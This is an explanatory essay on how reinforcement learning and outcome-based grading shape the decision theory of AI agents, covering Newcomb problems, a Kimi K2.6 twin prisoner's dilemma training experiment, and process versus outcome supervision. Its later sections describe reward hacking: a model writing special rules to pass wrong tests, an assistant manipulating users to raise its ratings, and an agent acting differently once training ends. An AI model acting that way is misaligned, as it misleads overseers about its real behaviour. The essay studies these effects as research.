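The theorem assumes that the learner eventually takes the action with the highest estimate almost all the time, and that its estimates become accurate if its policy settles down. Then any policy it settles on must be strongly ratifiable in the situations it keeps returning to. If the policy still included an inferior action there, the learner would accurately estimate that action as worse and move away from it. Bell and colleagues show that several standard algorithms, including Q-learning and SARSA, meet the accuracy condition if the environment responds smoothly to changes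 in the policy, the agent never stops exploring and its learning rates are suitable.

If the agent stops exploring other actions, the theorem guarantees only weak ratifiability, which requires that the actions the policy takes have equal expected rewards. Any policy that always takes the same action, such as one-boxing, meets this condition. So an agent that starts out one-boxing and never tries two-boxing could keep one-boxing, because it would never discover the extra 5.

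### The predictor's target

In most versions of Newcomb's problem, as Bell and colleagues point out, the predictor forecasts the action itself with some fixed accuracy, and the agent cannot randomise in a way that escapes the forecast. Each action then has an average payoff that doesn't depend on the agent's policy, so ordinary reinforcement learning applies. With the usual dollar amounts, the two cases look like this:

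| | Predictor forecasts the action, 90% accurate | Predictor knows the probability *p* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average for one box | $900,000 | *p* × $1,000,000 |
| Average for both boxes | $101,000 | *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |
| What a learner that keeps exploring settles on | One box | Both boxes |

Suppose *p* is 70% in the second case. The agent in effect picks its action at random, and the predictor knows the probabilities but not the outcome. The opaque box is therefore full 70% of the time whether the agent takes one box or two. Since the action gives no evidence about what is in the box, its value depends only on what it causes.

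This makes "reinforcement learning teaches CDT" a slightly misleading summary. The law of effect still tracks E[U | *a*], but in the second case, at a fixed policy, the learner's actions are no longer evidence about what the boxes contain. E[U | *a*] therefore equals E[U | do(*a*)], so an EDT agent that knew its own *p* would also take both boxes.

Bell and colleagues think their predictor is the more realistic one for AI, because a program can choose at least pseudo-randomly and someone with its code can work out the odds. They also expect most real settings to be only partly Newcomb-like. For example, most of what a self-driving car encounters depends on what it does, and only some of it on what other drivers have come to expect.

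The outcome also depends on whether the learner assigns values to whole policies or to individual actions. Suppose it scores policies by taking one box 90% of the time for a month, then 10% of the time for a month, and comparing its earnings. In the version with payoffs of 10 and 5, it averages 9.5 a round in the first month and 5.5 in the second, so it moves towards one-boxing. Bell and colleagues note that earlier work on learning in Newcomb-like problems mostly used this set-up, and that such learners end up with the policy that has the highest evidential expected utility. Standard algorithms assign values to actions, largely because engineers have developed those methods furthest.

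### Learners that never settle

In some environments, a value-based learner cannot settle on any policy. In the Death in Damascus puzzle, Death will come tomorrow to either Damascus or Aleppo, and the agent dies if it is in the same city. Death predicts the agent's policy and chooses each city with the same probability as the agent does. The agent gets a reward of 10 for escaping and 0 for dying. Choosing each city half the time is the best policy and the only strongly ratifiable one.

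An ε-greedy learner takes the action it currently rates highest, except on a small share ε of trials when it chooses at random, so it can never split its choices evenly. Whenever it favours Damascus, Death goes there, Aleppo starts to look better, and the learner switches. A softmax learner can do better because its choice probabilities change smoothly with its value estimates. Bell and colleagues simulated a version in which meeting Death in Aleppo is worth 5 instead of 0. The only ratifiable policy in that version is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time, and softmax learners reliably found it as long as they reduced their randomness slowly enough.

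But softmax learners can also fail. Bell and colleagues constructed a problem with three actions in which the only ratifiable policy is to mix them equally, and proved that a broad class of learners, including softmax, almost surely never settles on that policy or any other. They suspect the same is true of rock-paper-scissors when the opponent plays with the agent's own probabilities, a win is worth 1 and a loss is worth −10. In their ε-greedy simulations of that game, the agents kept changing which action they favoured, and favoured each one for longer than the last.

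A ratifiable policy can also be mediocre. Suppose two copies earn 2 each if both choose *a*, 1 each if both choose *b*, and nothing if they differ. Always choosing *b* is strongly ratifiable, because a copy that switched to *a* alone would earn nothing. A learner can therefore get stuck at half the possible reward.

These theorems cover algorithms that learn a value for each action. Bell and colleagues left policy-gradient methods, which adjust action probabilities directly, for later work. Developers commonly train language models with these methods, and a 2026 experiment used one on a large model.

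### Training Kimi K2.6 against its copies

The experiment, described in the research note *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, used Kimi K2.6, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot. In each problem, Kimi had to choose between two actions while another instance of the same model, reading the same text, did likewise. The payoffs were those of a prisoner's dilemma:

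| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi cooperates | +1 | −1 |
| Kimi defects | +2 | 0 |

When Kimi cooperates, it loses one point and the copy gains two. If *x* is 1 when Kimi cooperates and 0 when it defects, and *y* is defined the same way for the copy, Kimi's score is 2*y* − *x*.

For each problem the researchers sampled a group of 16 answers from Kimi and graded each by the points that its choice would earn on average against the other 15. They then made answers that scored above the group's average more likely and answers that scored below it less likely. Suppose a share *c* of a large group cooperates. The average *y* that any member faces is *c*, so the scores are:

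- A cooperator: 2*c* − 1
- A defector: 2*c*
- Average of the group: *c* × (2*c* − 1) + (1 − *c*) × 2*c* = *c*

A defector scores one point more than a cooperator. If 90% of the group cooperates, cooperators score 0.8 and defectors 1.8. Training strengthens defection because defectors score above the average of 0.9. As *c* falls, the average score falls from nearly 1 towards 0. In a group of 16, the gap between defectors and cooperators is slightly wider, at 17/15 points, because no answer plays against itself. If all 16 answers make the same choice, the group has no effect on training because every score equals the average.

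A commenter on the note compared this falling average to brain damage, because a learning algorithm is supposed to raise the reward. One of the researchers replied that the algorithm improves the policy against copies held fixed. By the payoffs above, a Kimi that always defects would earn 1.8 against an opponent that cooperates 90% of the time, while a Kimi that also cooperates 90% of the time would earn 0.9. But the opponent is a copy, so it changes too. As in the Newcomb problem of Bell and colleagues, training accounts for the one point Kimi loses by cooperating but not for the two points it would gain from the copies if its policy were more cooperative.

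The researchers wrote 32 problems and chose them so that Kimi's initial rate of cooperation varied. In one, two stallholders at a fair must each decide whether to keep the standard price or slash it. In some problems, the researchers raised the reward for defecting alone from 2 to 10. None contained words such as "prisoner", "cooperate", "twin" or "decision theory", but Kimi still reliably recognised the game. Each training step used 16 answers to each of the 32 problems, and training converged after 70 steps, or about 36,000 answers. The researchers trained only a small set of added weights (a rank-32 LoRA) and did not tune the settings.

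As the theory predicts, training makes a model defect in this game. To test whether it also changes the model's opinions, the researchers asked Kimi 1,000 times which decision theory it thinks is correct. After training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT.

They also tested Kimi on DTBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, 407 of the questions have objectively correct answers and another 130 measure attitudes, such as whether a model recommends taking one box. After training, Kimi changed 24 of its attitude answers from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 in the other direction. It changed one more from agreeing with neither theory to agreeing with CDT. On net, Kimi switched from EDT to CDT on about 32% of the questions where it had originally agreed only with EDT.

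Only three of the 24 questions were prisoner's dilemmas against copies. Seven involved a predictor, eight involved several parties, three were stag hunts (games in which cooperating is the better choice only if the other player also cooperates) and three were abstract. This variety is the strongest part of the evidence, because a model that had only learned to defect against its copies would not be expected to change its answers to the predictor questions.

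The new opinions were not very firm, however. When asked directly, Kimi called cooperation in a twin prisoner's dilemma irrational in none of 20 attempts before training and in 18 of 20 after it. When asked whether LessWrong, an online forum where most users favour one-boxing, recommends irrational behaviour in the same game, it never said yes, before or after. If the question mentioned the forum, Kimi tended to reason its way to the view that cooperation is rational. Another question cited a survey of LessWrong users and asked whether Kimi sided more with EDT or CDT. The share of CDT answers rose from 11.8% to 25.4% after training, but EDT remained the usual answer.

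The researchers claim only to have shown that the effect is possible. They designed the experiment to make the effect easy to observe, and think it very unlikely that a company would train a model on problems so close to the twin prisoner's dilemma. In more general training with several agents, the pressure towards CDT may be weaker and noisier, though the total amount of such training could be far larger. They have no good estimate of the effect in commercial models, and say that later training towards a preferred view might easily override the effect.

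### Two ways to reward cooperation

An overseer who wants copies to cooperate could base the grades on a different goal or a different decision theory. The experiment included neither change. The calculations below use the note's payoffs but do not appear in it.

Suppose the overseer grades each answer on the pair's total points. The total is (2*y* − *x*) + (2*x* − *y*) = *x* + *y*, so each act of cooperation adds one point whatever the copy does, and a CDT agent would cooperate as readily as an EDT agent. This grading changes the goal by rewarding each player for its partner's points too, and it doesn't teach the agent how to treat correlated choices. The same agent could still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, where it has no partner whose points would count.

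Suppose the overseer still cares only about the player's own points, but sees only the player's action and uses EDT to estimate the result. If she is sure that the copy makes the same choice, she awards 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting. Oesterheld proved that a CDT agent follows the overseer's decision theory when the overseer sees only the action, so the agent here will follow EDT.

| Basis of the grade | Cooperate | Defect | What differs from the experiment |
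| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Own points against the group | 2*c* − 1 | 2*c* | Nothing |
| The pair's total points | 1 + *c* | *c* | The goal |
| Own points as an EDT overseer expects them | 1 | 0 | The decision theory |

A CDT overseer would award the same scores as the top row if she expected the copy to cooperate with probability *c*. Averaging over the group works like a causal estimate because it holds the other answers fixed while varying one.

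The EDT overseer's grades depend on how closely she thinks the copies' choices match. If she puts the chance of a match at *m* whichever action she sees, she awards 2*m* − 1 for cooperating and 2(1 − *m*) for defecting, so she favours cooperation only if *m* is above 75%. Two copies of a model needn't match that often, since each samples its answer separately. In the note's example, an EDT agent considers every rate of cooperation between 0% and 100% equally likely, so its own choice to cooperate raises the chance that its copy cooperates to only two-thirds. It then expects 1/3 of a point from cooperating and 2/3 from defecting, so it defects. An agent that knew its exact rate from experiments on itself would learn nothing about its copy from its own choice and would also defect.

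The same applies to an overseer who has watched thousands of samples and knows *c*, the rate at which the agent cooperates. One more action gives her no new evidence about the copy, so her EDT grades become 2*c* − 1 for cooperating and 2*c* for defecting, the same grades that taught Kimi to defect. Her EDT grades can reward cooperation only if she grades before she has measured *c*.

This also affects how much the Kimi result shows about decision theory. If EDT can recommend defecting in this game, training that rewards defection doesn't necessarily penalise EDT. A commenter who favours functional decision theory (FDT) thought that FDT probably should recommend defection here too. The commenter suggested that Kimi moved towards CDT because CDT offers the most straightforward argument for defecting, and because people generally associate CDT with defection. That seems plausible. If so, Kimi's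 opinions changed partly because of which arguments usually accompany which behaviour in the text it learned from.

### Whether a reward-seeker would use CDT

In March 2026, Alex Mallen argued on the blog of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from powerful AI, that causal decision theory (CDT) is likely to carry over from training if the agent is a reward-seeker. A reward-seeker chooses actions because it believes the grader will reward them. If it kept using CDT, it would defect against its own copies and break commitments that nothing enforced.

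Mallen accepts that an agent can behave like a CDT agent in training without being one. It might be imitating CDT for reasons of its own, or have picked up another tendency that happened to earn reward. The argument concerns agents that want reward on the current episode, which is the single attempt at a task whose reward reinforces the action. Suppose such an agent gave up a little reward now because doing so was evidence that its copies would do the same in other episodes. Training would reinforce that action less than a selfish one, and would gradually remove the habit.

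One of several objections from readers on the Redwood Research blog was that actions in training carry no evidence about what the other copy will do only because each copy draws its random numbers separately. If the trainer gave both copies the same random numbers, they would always act alike. By the formula 2*y* − *x*, cooperating would then always earn 1 and defecting 0, so training would favour cooperation. The reader conceded that nobody trains models this way in practice, but the objection shows that the pressure towards CDT comes from how trainers arrange the sampling.

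The same reader wondered whether the result depends on a baseline, the average score that trainers subtract before they reinforce an answer. Suppose the game has several versions, and the twin follows the agent's policy more closely in some than in others. An agent that cooperates with its close twins will earn more in those versions, and without a baseline, training might credit cooperation for the difference. This objection seems weaker, because subtracting the average mainly removes noise, as one of the Kimi researchers explained to a commenter with a similar question. If 90% of a group cooperates, the raw scores of 0.8 for cooperation and 1.8 for defection reinforce both actions, but the probabilities must still add up to 1, so on average defection gains at the expense of cooperation. An occasional step may go the other way, for instance when every sampled answer happens to cooperate.

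The reader's remaining doubt was about deployment. An agent that understands its situation could apply FDT in both training and deployment, reasoning that its actions were not evidence about anything in training but are evidence in deployment. It would then have defected in training and would cooperate afterwards. The Kimi experiment bears on this only indirectly. The change in Kimi's answers spread well beyond the game it had played, which fits Mallen's expectation, but the researchers did not establish that Kimi seeks reward or test what it does when it believes training is over.

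### What more capable models say

So far, the models with the most training have moved away from CDT, although they might be expected to favour it most if outcome grading pushes models towards it. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding, from its evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, that more capable models have attitudes more favourable to EDT. Oesterheld and others had found the same trend earlier with DTBench. The Kimi researchers likewise describe stronger models as less sympathetic to CDT.

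Confusion about the theories is unlikely to explain this. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld et al., August 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of DTBench's objective questions correctly. Kimi still answered just under 90% of them correctly after its training, so it had changed its view of CDT without losing its understanding of the alternatives.

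A model described as "favourable to EDT" may actually prefer FDT. A commenter on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of the documentation for that model, notes that EDT and theories such as FDT give different answers on only a few DTBench questions, so a model that prefers FDT will usually count as agreeing with EDT. When the Kimi researchers asked the open question about the correct theory, Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each named FDT in all 100 attempts. When Kimi favoured a theory other than CDT, it was also mostly FDT or a related theory.

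The cause of the trend is unclear. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, an informal survey of leading models, found that they all favored one-boxing and suggested that they may have learned this view from online writing about decision theory. A commenter on the Kimi note suspected that models give the answer the questioner seems to want, since someone who brings up FDT probably admires it.

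Kundu and colleagues tested choices as well as opinions by having nine models play a prisoner's dilemma, sampling each decision ten times. They gave the models a score from 0% to 100% for how similar the other player was to them. When the instructions didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. With a similarity score, six of the nine, including Kimi K2.6, went from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100%, and most of the change came between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score and tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, its highest rate, but never cooperated at 100%.

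According to a judge model's assessment of their reasoning, the players mostly aimed at their own payoff, rarely showed concern for the joint payoff, and relied more on the link between the two choices as similarity rose. In most of these models, then, EDT-like reasoning can guide both choices and stated opinions, at least when the instructions draw attention to similarity.

One of DTBench's developers, commenting on the Kimi note, reads the trend as evidence that AI companies have not yet done much training that would reverse it. The developer added that the team built the benchmark partly to detect such a reversal. One of the Kimi researchers thinks companies probably also train groups of agents on shared rewards. If so, agents following either theory would have reason to cooperate, and training would do little to push them towards CDT.

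## What a result reveals about the reasoning behind it

Shared rewards favour neither CDT nor EDT because agents following either theory cooperate and get the same results. More generally, grading outcomes can distinguish between two decision procedures only if they lead to different results in the cases the overseer grades. Otherwise training could produce either one, and the overseer may not find out which the agent has until it meets a case where they diverge.

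### The informativeness principle

In *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979), the economist Bengt Holmström showed that an employer who already pays for results should also base pay on another signal if it carries information about the worker's conduct that the results do not. This is called the informativeness principle. The worker in his model dislikes risk, and an informative signal lets the employer motivate the same effort while making the worker's pay depend less on luck.

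With two possible procedures, A and B, a result *x* and a further signal *y*, the condition concerns the likelihood ratio

P(*x*, *y* | A) / P(*x*, *y* | B).

The signal is informative if this ratio changes with *y* while *x* stays the same. Otherwise, the employer gains nothing from *y*.

Suppose the hospital assistant follows one of two procedures. The careful one works from the patient's latest blood test, and the habitual one recommends the ward's usual treatment. The usual treatment is good enough that 80% of patients recover under either procedure. The assistant's note mentions the blood test 90% of the time under the careful procedure and 30% under the habitual one.

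| What the overseer sees | Careful | Habitual | Likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recovery | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Death | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Recovery, note mentions the test | 0.72 | 0.24 | 3 |
| Recovery, note omits the test | 0.08 | 0.56 | 1/7 |
| Death, note mentions the test | 0.18 | 0.06 | 3 |
| Death, note omits the test | 0.02 | 0.14 | 1/7 |

The first two ratios are 1, so the overseer can't determine which procedure the assistant uses, however many recoveries and deaths she sees. If the reward is 1 for a recovery and 0 for a death, both procedures earn 0.8 on average, and the assistant keeps whichever procedure it started with or drifted into. The note does distinguish them. A discharge form that records only whether the patient recovered would not, because once she knows the result, the form's contents are equally likely under both procedures.

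The difference matters when the assistant moves to a ward where the usual treatment is wrong. The principle also assumes that the signal is reliable. If the overseer starts rewarding notes that mention the blood test, a habitual assistant may learn to mention the test without using it, and the ratio will fall back towards 1.

### Learning about steps from totals

Many tasks consist of a long series of steps with a single grade at the end. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under certain conditions, an agent learns only modestly faster when every step is graded.

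To see how this is possible, consider a task with two steps and two options at each. The learner sees only total rewards:

- A, then C: 0.9
- A, then D: 0.7
- B, then C: 0.5

From these it can work out that A is worth 0.4 more than B, and C 0.2 more than D. It can also predict that B followed by D would earn 0.3, although it has never seen that combination. It cannot tell whether A earned 0.5 and C 0.4, or A 0.6 and C 0.3, but the best plan is the same either way.

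Jia and colleagues do the same on a larger scale. They take a set of recorded attempts, find the step rewards whose sums best fit the recorded totals, and hand these estimates to any algorithm that needs a reward for each step. The error in the estimated value of a policy is then at most about

*H*<sup>3/2</sup> × √(*C* × log(|*R*|/δ) / *n*),

where *H* is the number of steps, *n* the number of recorded attempts, |*R*| the number of reward functions under consideration and δ the chance that the bound fails. *C* measures coverage. It is the largest factor by which the new policy takes some action in some situation more often than the policy that produced the records. If *C* stays the same, a task with twice as many steps needs about eight times as many attempts, which is a manageable increase.

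The choice of *C* makes the result surprising. Suppose a task has 20 steps with two options each, the situation at each step doesn't depend on earlier choices, and the choices in the recorded attempts were random. Each option appears half the time, so *C* is 2. Any particular sequence of 20 choices appears on average once in 1,048,576 attempts, so a simpler analysis that required the records to cover whole sequences would replace the 2 with about a million.

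The theorem assumes that the attempts were collected beforehand, the total is the sum of the step rewards, the true reward function is among those the learner considers, and the coverage is good. The last assumption can easily fail for language models. If the "situation" is all the text so far, two different solutions never arrive at the same situation, so covering every situation means covering every whole solution. Jia and colleagues concede this for direct preference optimization, a common training method, when it treats each word fragment as an action.

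They also examine a popular way of grading steps by results, in which the agent is restarted from a given step many times to count how often it succeeds. They prove that the change in the success rate is a sound reward for a step, because the changes add up to the policy's total improvement. Rewarding the success rate itself can lead to a bad policy, since an agent could collect that reward repeatedly by passing through promising situations.

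*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that chooses its own attempts. With good coverage, the total reward for an attempt is again nearly as useful as a reward for each step. But fitting the rewards first and then acting on them can now fail, because a wrong estimate may keep the learner away from the attempts that would correct it. The paper's algorithm therefore estimates rewards and future values together.

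Chen and colleagues also construct a two-step problem in which learning from total rewards is far harder than learning from step rewards. The reward depends on *d* unknown numbers. A learner that sees both step rewards can get within ε of the best policy in about *d*²/ε² attempts, but one that sees only their total needs a number of attempts that grows exponentially with *d*. Doubling *d* quadruples the first learner's attempts and roughly squares the second's.

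### How the signal fades over a long chain

*The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) considers what a pass or fail at the end of a chain of steps reveals about one early step. In its model, work in progress is in one of a few underlying states, such as "on track" or "off track". Later steps sometimes correct a bad start or spoil a good one, so the results of good and bad starts become more similar as more steps follow.

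Suppose work is either on track or off track, with a 5% chance of switching at each step. Work that is on track now has a 67% chance of being on track ten steps later, compared with 33% for work that is off track now. After 40 steps, the chances are 50.7% and 49.3%. If the work passes whenever it ends on track, an overseer who wants at most a 5% chance of error either way needs about 20 results to tell whether the work started off track ten steps earlier, and about 12,000 if it started 40 steps earlier.

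Emadi's general bound on the number of results is

*n* ≥ (1 − ε)² / (η<sup>*k*</sup> × Δ²).

Here *k* is the number of steps between the step being judged and the result, ε is the sum of the two error rates, and Δ² measures how different a good and a bad step look immediately afterwards. The contraction coefficient η is the largest share of that difference that can remain after one more step. In the two-state example, η is 0.81. With a million results and Δ² at 0.1, an overseer can judge a step up to roughly 110 steps before the result if η is 0.9, but only about 32 if η is 0.7.

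More attempts from the same starting point help less than independent attempts would, because they tend to fail together. If the correlation between attempts is 0.2, even 500 of them are worth no more than five independent ones. Emadi measured a correlation of about 0.49 in language models' solutions to school mathematics problems, which means that any number of attempts is worth at most about two independent ones.

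Emadi adds that the sum of the step grades can be the wrong target. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time averages 99 correct steps out of 100, but if the steps are independent, it gets all 100 right only 37% of the time. Only the second figure matters for a proof, because one error invalidates the whole proof.

### When a verdict depends on checking the steps

A grade on the final result can train a model to examine individual steps, if examining them is how the model earns the grade. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) trained models to mark mathematical solutions written by other models. The marker reads a problem and a solution, reasons in writing, labels each step valid or invalid, and predicts whether the solution is correct overall. It receives a reward of 1 if that prediction is right and 0 if it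 is wrong, with no reward for the step labels.

Fan and colleagues prove that the written reasoning must contain at least this much information about which steps are valid:

H(*D* | *R*) − H<sub>b</sub>(*P*<sub>e</sub>) − H(*D* | *Y*, *R*).

All three terms measure uncertainty in bits. The first is how unsure the marker would be about the verdict *D* if it had only its initial impression *R*, before reasoning. The second depends on the marker's final error rate *P*<sub>e</sub>. The third is the uncertainty about the verdict that would remain even if the marker knew the true step labels *Y*.

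If the marker starts at even odds, the first term is 1 bit. With a final error rate of 5%, the second term is 0.29, and if the step labels almost determine the verdict, the third might be 0.1. The reasoning must then contain at least 0.61 bits about the steps. With a 20% error rate and a third term of 0.3, the total is slightly below zero, so we can't conclude that the reasoning contains any information about the steps.

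This guarantee is fairly weak. If a solution is correct exactly when all its steps are, then knowing whether the solution is correct already tells us something about the steps. A marker could satisfy the bound by writing only "there is a mistake somewhere", without finding the mistake.

The experiments are more convincing. ProcessBench tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution or confirm that there is none. This training, which used only 3,200 solutions labelled right or wrong, raised a small Qwen model's score from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100. An earlier model trained on human labels for each step scored 56.5, although it started from a different base model. On tasks where an agent uses tools, the same Qwen model's accuracy at finding the first error rose only from 43.7% to 49.1%. Fan and colleagues had predicted a weaker effect where success depends only loosely on whether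 the steps are valid.

### Where the theorems conflict

| Work | What the learner must find | Main conditions | Finding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jia and colleagues | A policy with nearly the best results | Recorded attempts cover each action well; the total is a sum | Totals are nearly as good as step rewards |
| Chen and colleagues | The same, from attempts it chooses | Good coverage, or only a simple reward function | Nearly as good with coverage; sometimes exponentially worse without it |
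| Emadi | Whether one early step was sound | Each step blurs the difference; tests use only final results | The number of results needed grows exponentially with distance |
| Fan and colleagues | Whether a solution is correct | The verdict takes reasoning; valid steps nearly settle it | The reasoning must contain information about the steps |

These theorems are consistent with one another. Jia and colleagues claimed that totals are nearly as good as step rewards, but only for well-covered data. Chen and colleagues refute the claim that this is always true.

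Jia and Emadi can both be right because an agent can get nearly the best results without anyone knowing which of its early steps were sound. In the 40-step example, a bad start lowers the chance of passing by only 1.5 percentage points, a loss that a theorem about near-best results allows, so the agent may never learn to avoid it. But an overseer who cares whether the first step was sound has no practical way to find out from the results.

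Emadi gives another explanation for the difference, that coverage becomes exponentially worse in deep chains and so Jia's theorem doesn't apply. This may well be true when every text counts as its own state, but the fading signal doesn't imply it. In the two-state example, attempts that start at random are on track half the time at every step, so they cover both states well however long the chain is. The signal fades there because Emadi's tests use only the results. A learner that could recognise "on track" halfway through an attempt could first learn that this state leads to a pass, and then learn which early choices lead to it.

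Fan and colleagues' marker has this kind of ability because it can read the steps and has enough mathematical skill to check them. The final grade only has to show whether its checking led to the right verdict. Their guarantee weakens when later steps often correct earlier mistakes, because the verdict is then harder to predict from the step labels.

The disagreement is mainly about practice. Jia and colleagues think that any gap between training on results and training on steps probably comes from shortcomings of the algorithms. Emadi argues that on long chains the information is missing, so step labels become necessary. These can't both be the main explanation for the same language model on the same task. Which one is seems to depend on how well the model can tell that two differently worded solutions have reached the same point. Neither paper settles this, since Jia and colleagues' argument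 is theoretical and Emadi tested the fading of the signal only on artificial chains.

### Uesato's comparison on school mathematics

Uesato and colleagues made the first comprehensive comparison of the two kinds of training on a language task. They used GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, with 7,118 for training and 1,319 for testing. Every method started from the same 70-billion-parameter model.

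Their most result-based method showed the model five worked examples and had it write 96 solutions to each training problem. They kept the solutions with the right final answer, trained the model on them and repeated the cycle. Their simplest step-based method trained the model to imitate complete solutions written by people. They also trained two reward models, one on whether the final answer was right and one on human judgments of each step. They could use these to choose the best of 96 solutions to a test problem or to grade solutions during training.

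To measure unsound reasoning, people checked every step in 200 solutions with correct final answers from each of the main models.

| Training | How the solution was chosen | Wrong final answers | Unsound reasoning among right answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Final-answer reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
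| Grades from the final-answer reward model | Final-answer reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Imitating human solutions | Final-answer reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Step reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The first two rows show the classic result. The two methods were almost equally good at reaching the right answer, but the model trained on final answers was much more likely to reach it by unsound reasoning. The figures for reasoning are rough. The 19.8% becomes 7.9% if an error counts only when both raters marked it and 31.7% if one rater is enough, and the corresponding range for the 11.4% is 4.8% to 18.0%. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of training on final answers, because that model had only five human solutions to imitate, while the other had thousands.

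The third and fourth rows give a cleaner comparison. Neither model imitated the human solutions beyond its five examples or received any step labels. Unsound reasoning still fell from 12.4% to 5.5% when the grades came from a reward model instead of an answer key. Uesato and colleagues found that this reward model agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it was trained on just 77% of the time. They suspect that recognising a sound step was easier for it than working out the answer. So even when the labels contain only results, what the agent learns can depend on the model that turns those labels into grades.

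Training on final answers takes one to four tokens (words or parts of words) of human input per problem, while training on written solutions takes hundreds. For the step reward model, people marked 1,560 solutions, which gave 9,856 step labels.

Uesato and colleagues warn that mathematics is a favourable case for judging reasoning by its result, because bad reasoning rarely produces the right number. In other domains a bad process may improve the result, for example when an assistant raises its satisfaction ratings by manipulating its users.

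Later work has weakened one of their conclusions and strengthened another. They doubted that their finding about reward models would hold outside this kind of problem, but Fan and colleagues have since used final verdicts to train a strong step checker on much harder mathematics, with smaller gains on agent tasks. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) supports the other conclusion, describing a task in which an agent learned almost nothing from results. Training on an exact grade for the reasoning raised the agent's true score from 0.731 to an average of 0.871 over two runs. Training on results alone left it at 0.714, and 137 of the 150 training steps gave no learning signal.

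Uesato's answer key was also reliable, but many automatic graders are not. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that if the grader makes mistakes and there is no other information about correctness, even a complete record of the training is not enough to determine which rewarded answers were correct.

### Training on honest answers alone

*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025) reports an experiment in which training a model on approved answers was unsafe even though the grader made no mistakes. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, programming problems, each with a few test cases, one of which was wrong. A correct program would fail that test, so the model could pass it only by cheating, for instance by writing a special rule for that input.

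To generate training data, the researchers added an instruction to pass the tests even if that required special rules, and the model cheated 28% of the time. They sampled ten solutions to each problem, selected honest ones and used another model to filter out remaining cheats. One researcher then checked many of the 146 remaining examples by hand and removed two or three cheats that the filter had missed. They then deleted the instruction from the examples and trained the model on the problems, its written reasoning and its honest programs.

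The trained model cheated significantly more often on new problems of the same kind than it had before training. When the researchers left the instruction in the training examples, the same procedure made cheating less common, as one would expect.

The labels were correct, but they applied only to the finished program. In the training set, the reasoning in 50% of solutions mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that a test was wrong. In one solution, the model considered a special rule to get around the wrong tests, then decided to "implement the correct logic first". Training strengthened this reasoning along with the honest program that followed it. With the instruction removed, the model learned to reason this way without being asked.

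Some invented numbers show how cheating can rise even though every training example is honest. Suppose that before training, without the instruction, the model thinks about passing the tests on 10% of problems and cheats on half of those, so it cheats 5% of the time. After training, it thinks about the tests on 50% of problems and cheats on a fifth of those, so it cheats 10% of the time. It is less likely to cheat when it thinks about the tests, but it thinks about them five times as often.

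On this account, if a model already thinks about the tests on 90% of problems and cheats on half of those, its cheating rate would fall from 45% to 18%. The researchers found something similar when they trained other models on the same data. Cheating rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which had already cheated often before the training. But every model ended up cheating more than it did when the instruction stayed in the examples.

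The results from other models also count against the idea that the data carried only a hidden statistical trace of the instruction, since such traces mostly affect the model that produced them. A trace may still have contributed in GPT-4o-mini, where the effect was strongest. One commenter suggested training on the programs without the reasoning, and expected the increase to mostly vanish. The researchers agreed this test would be valuable but had not run it, so the evidence that the reasoning caused the increase is good but indirect.

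The researchers saw the same effect in a multiple-choice version of the task but have not tested it in other settings. They say it is almost certainly not why today's leading models cheat, since it depended on removing an instruction that had encouraged cheating. They worry that other kinds of training might also make a model think about cheating more often. If so, a perfect cheating detector would not prevent the problem.

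Another commenter pointed out that the experiment concerns only the reasoning a model writes down. Training makes the written words more likely through whatever internal change is easiest, which may not strengthen the computation that originally produced them.

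## How grading by results shapes attitudes to risk and luck

Even an overseer who records every result correctly has to convert results into grades, and her formula can make the agent more or less willing to take risks than she is. Suppose an employer wants the highest total yield and pays a bonus whenever a project yields 120 or more. Her employee can choose a safe project that yields 100 or a risky one that yields 160 or 20 with equal probability. Only the risky project can earn the bonus, which it does half the time, so the employee chooses it. The employer would prefer the safe project, because the risky one averages 90, which is 10 less even before she pays any bonus.

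If *g*(*y*) is the grade for a result *y*, an agent that maximizes its expected grade ranks its options by E[*g*(*y*)]. In decision theory, the shape of an agent's utility function determines its attitude to risk, and here the shape of *g* does. A grade that rises in proportion to the result makes the agent neutral about risk. A grade that rises more and more slowly makes it cautious, because a loss lowers the grade more than an equal gain raises it. With a bonus threshold, the agent takes its safe option if that reaches the threshold and gambles otherwise. The table adds a second risky project, which yields 220 or 20 and averages 120.

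| Grade | Safe project (100) | Risky project (160 or 20) | Risky project (220 or 20) | Agent's choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The yield itself | 100 | 90 | 120 | 220 or 20 |
| 1 point at 120 or more | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Either risky project |
| 1 point at 80 or more | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Safe |
| Square root of the yield | 10 | 8.6 | 9.7 | Safe |

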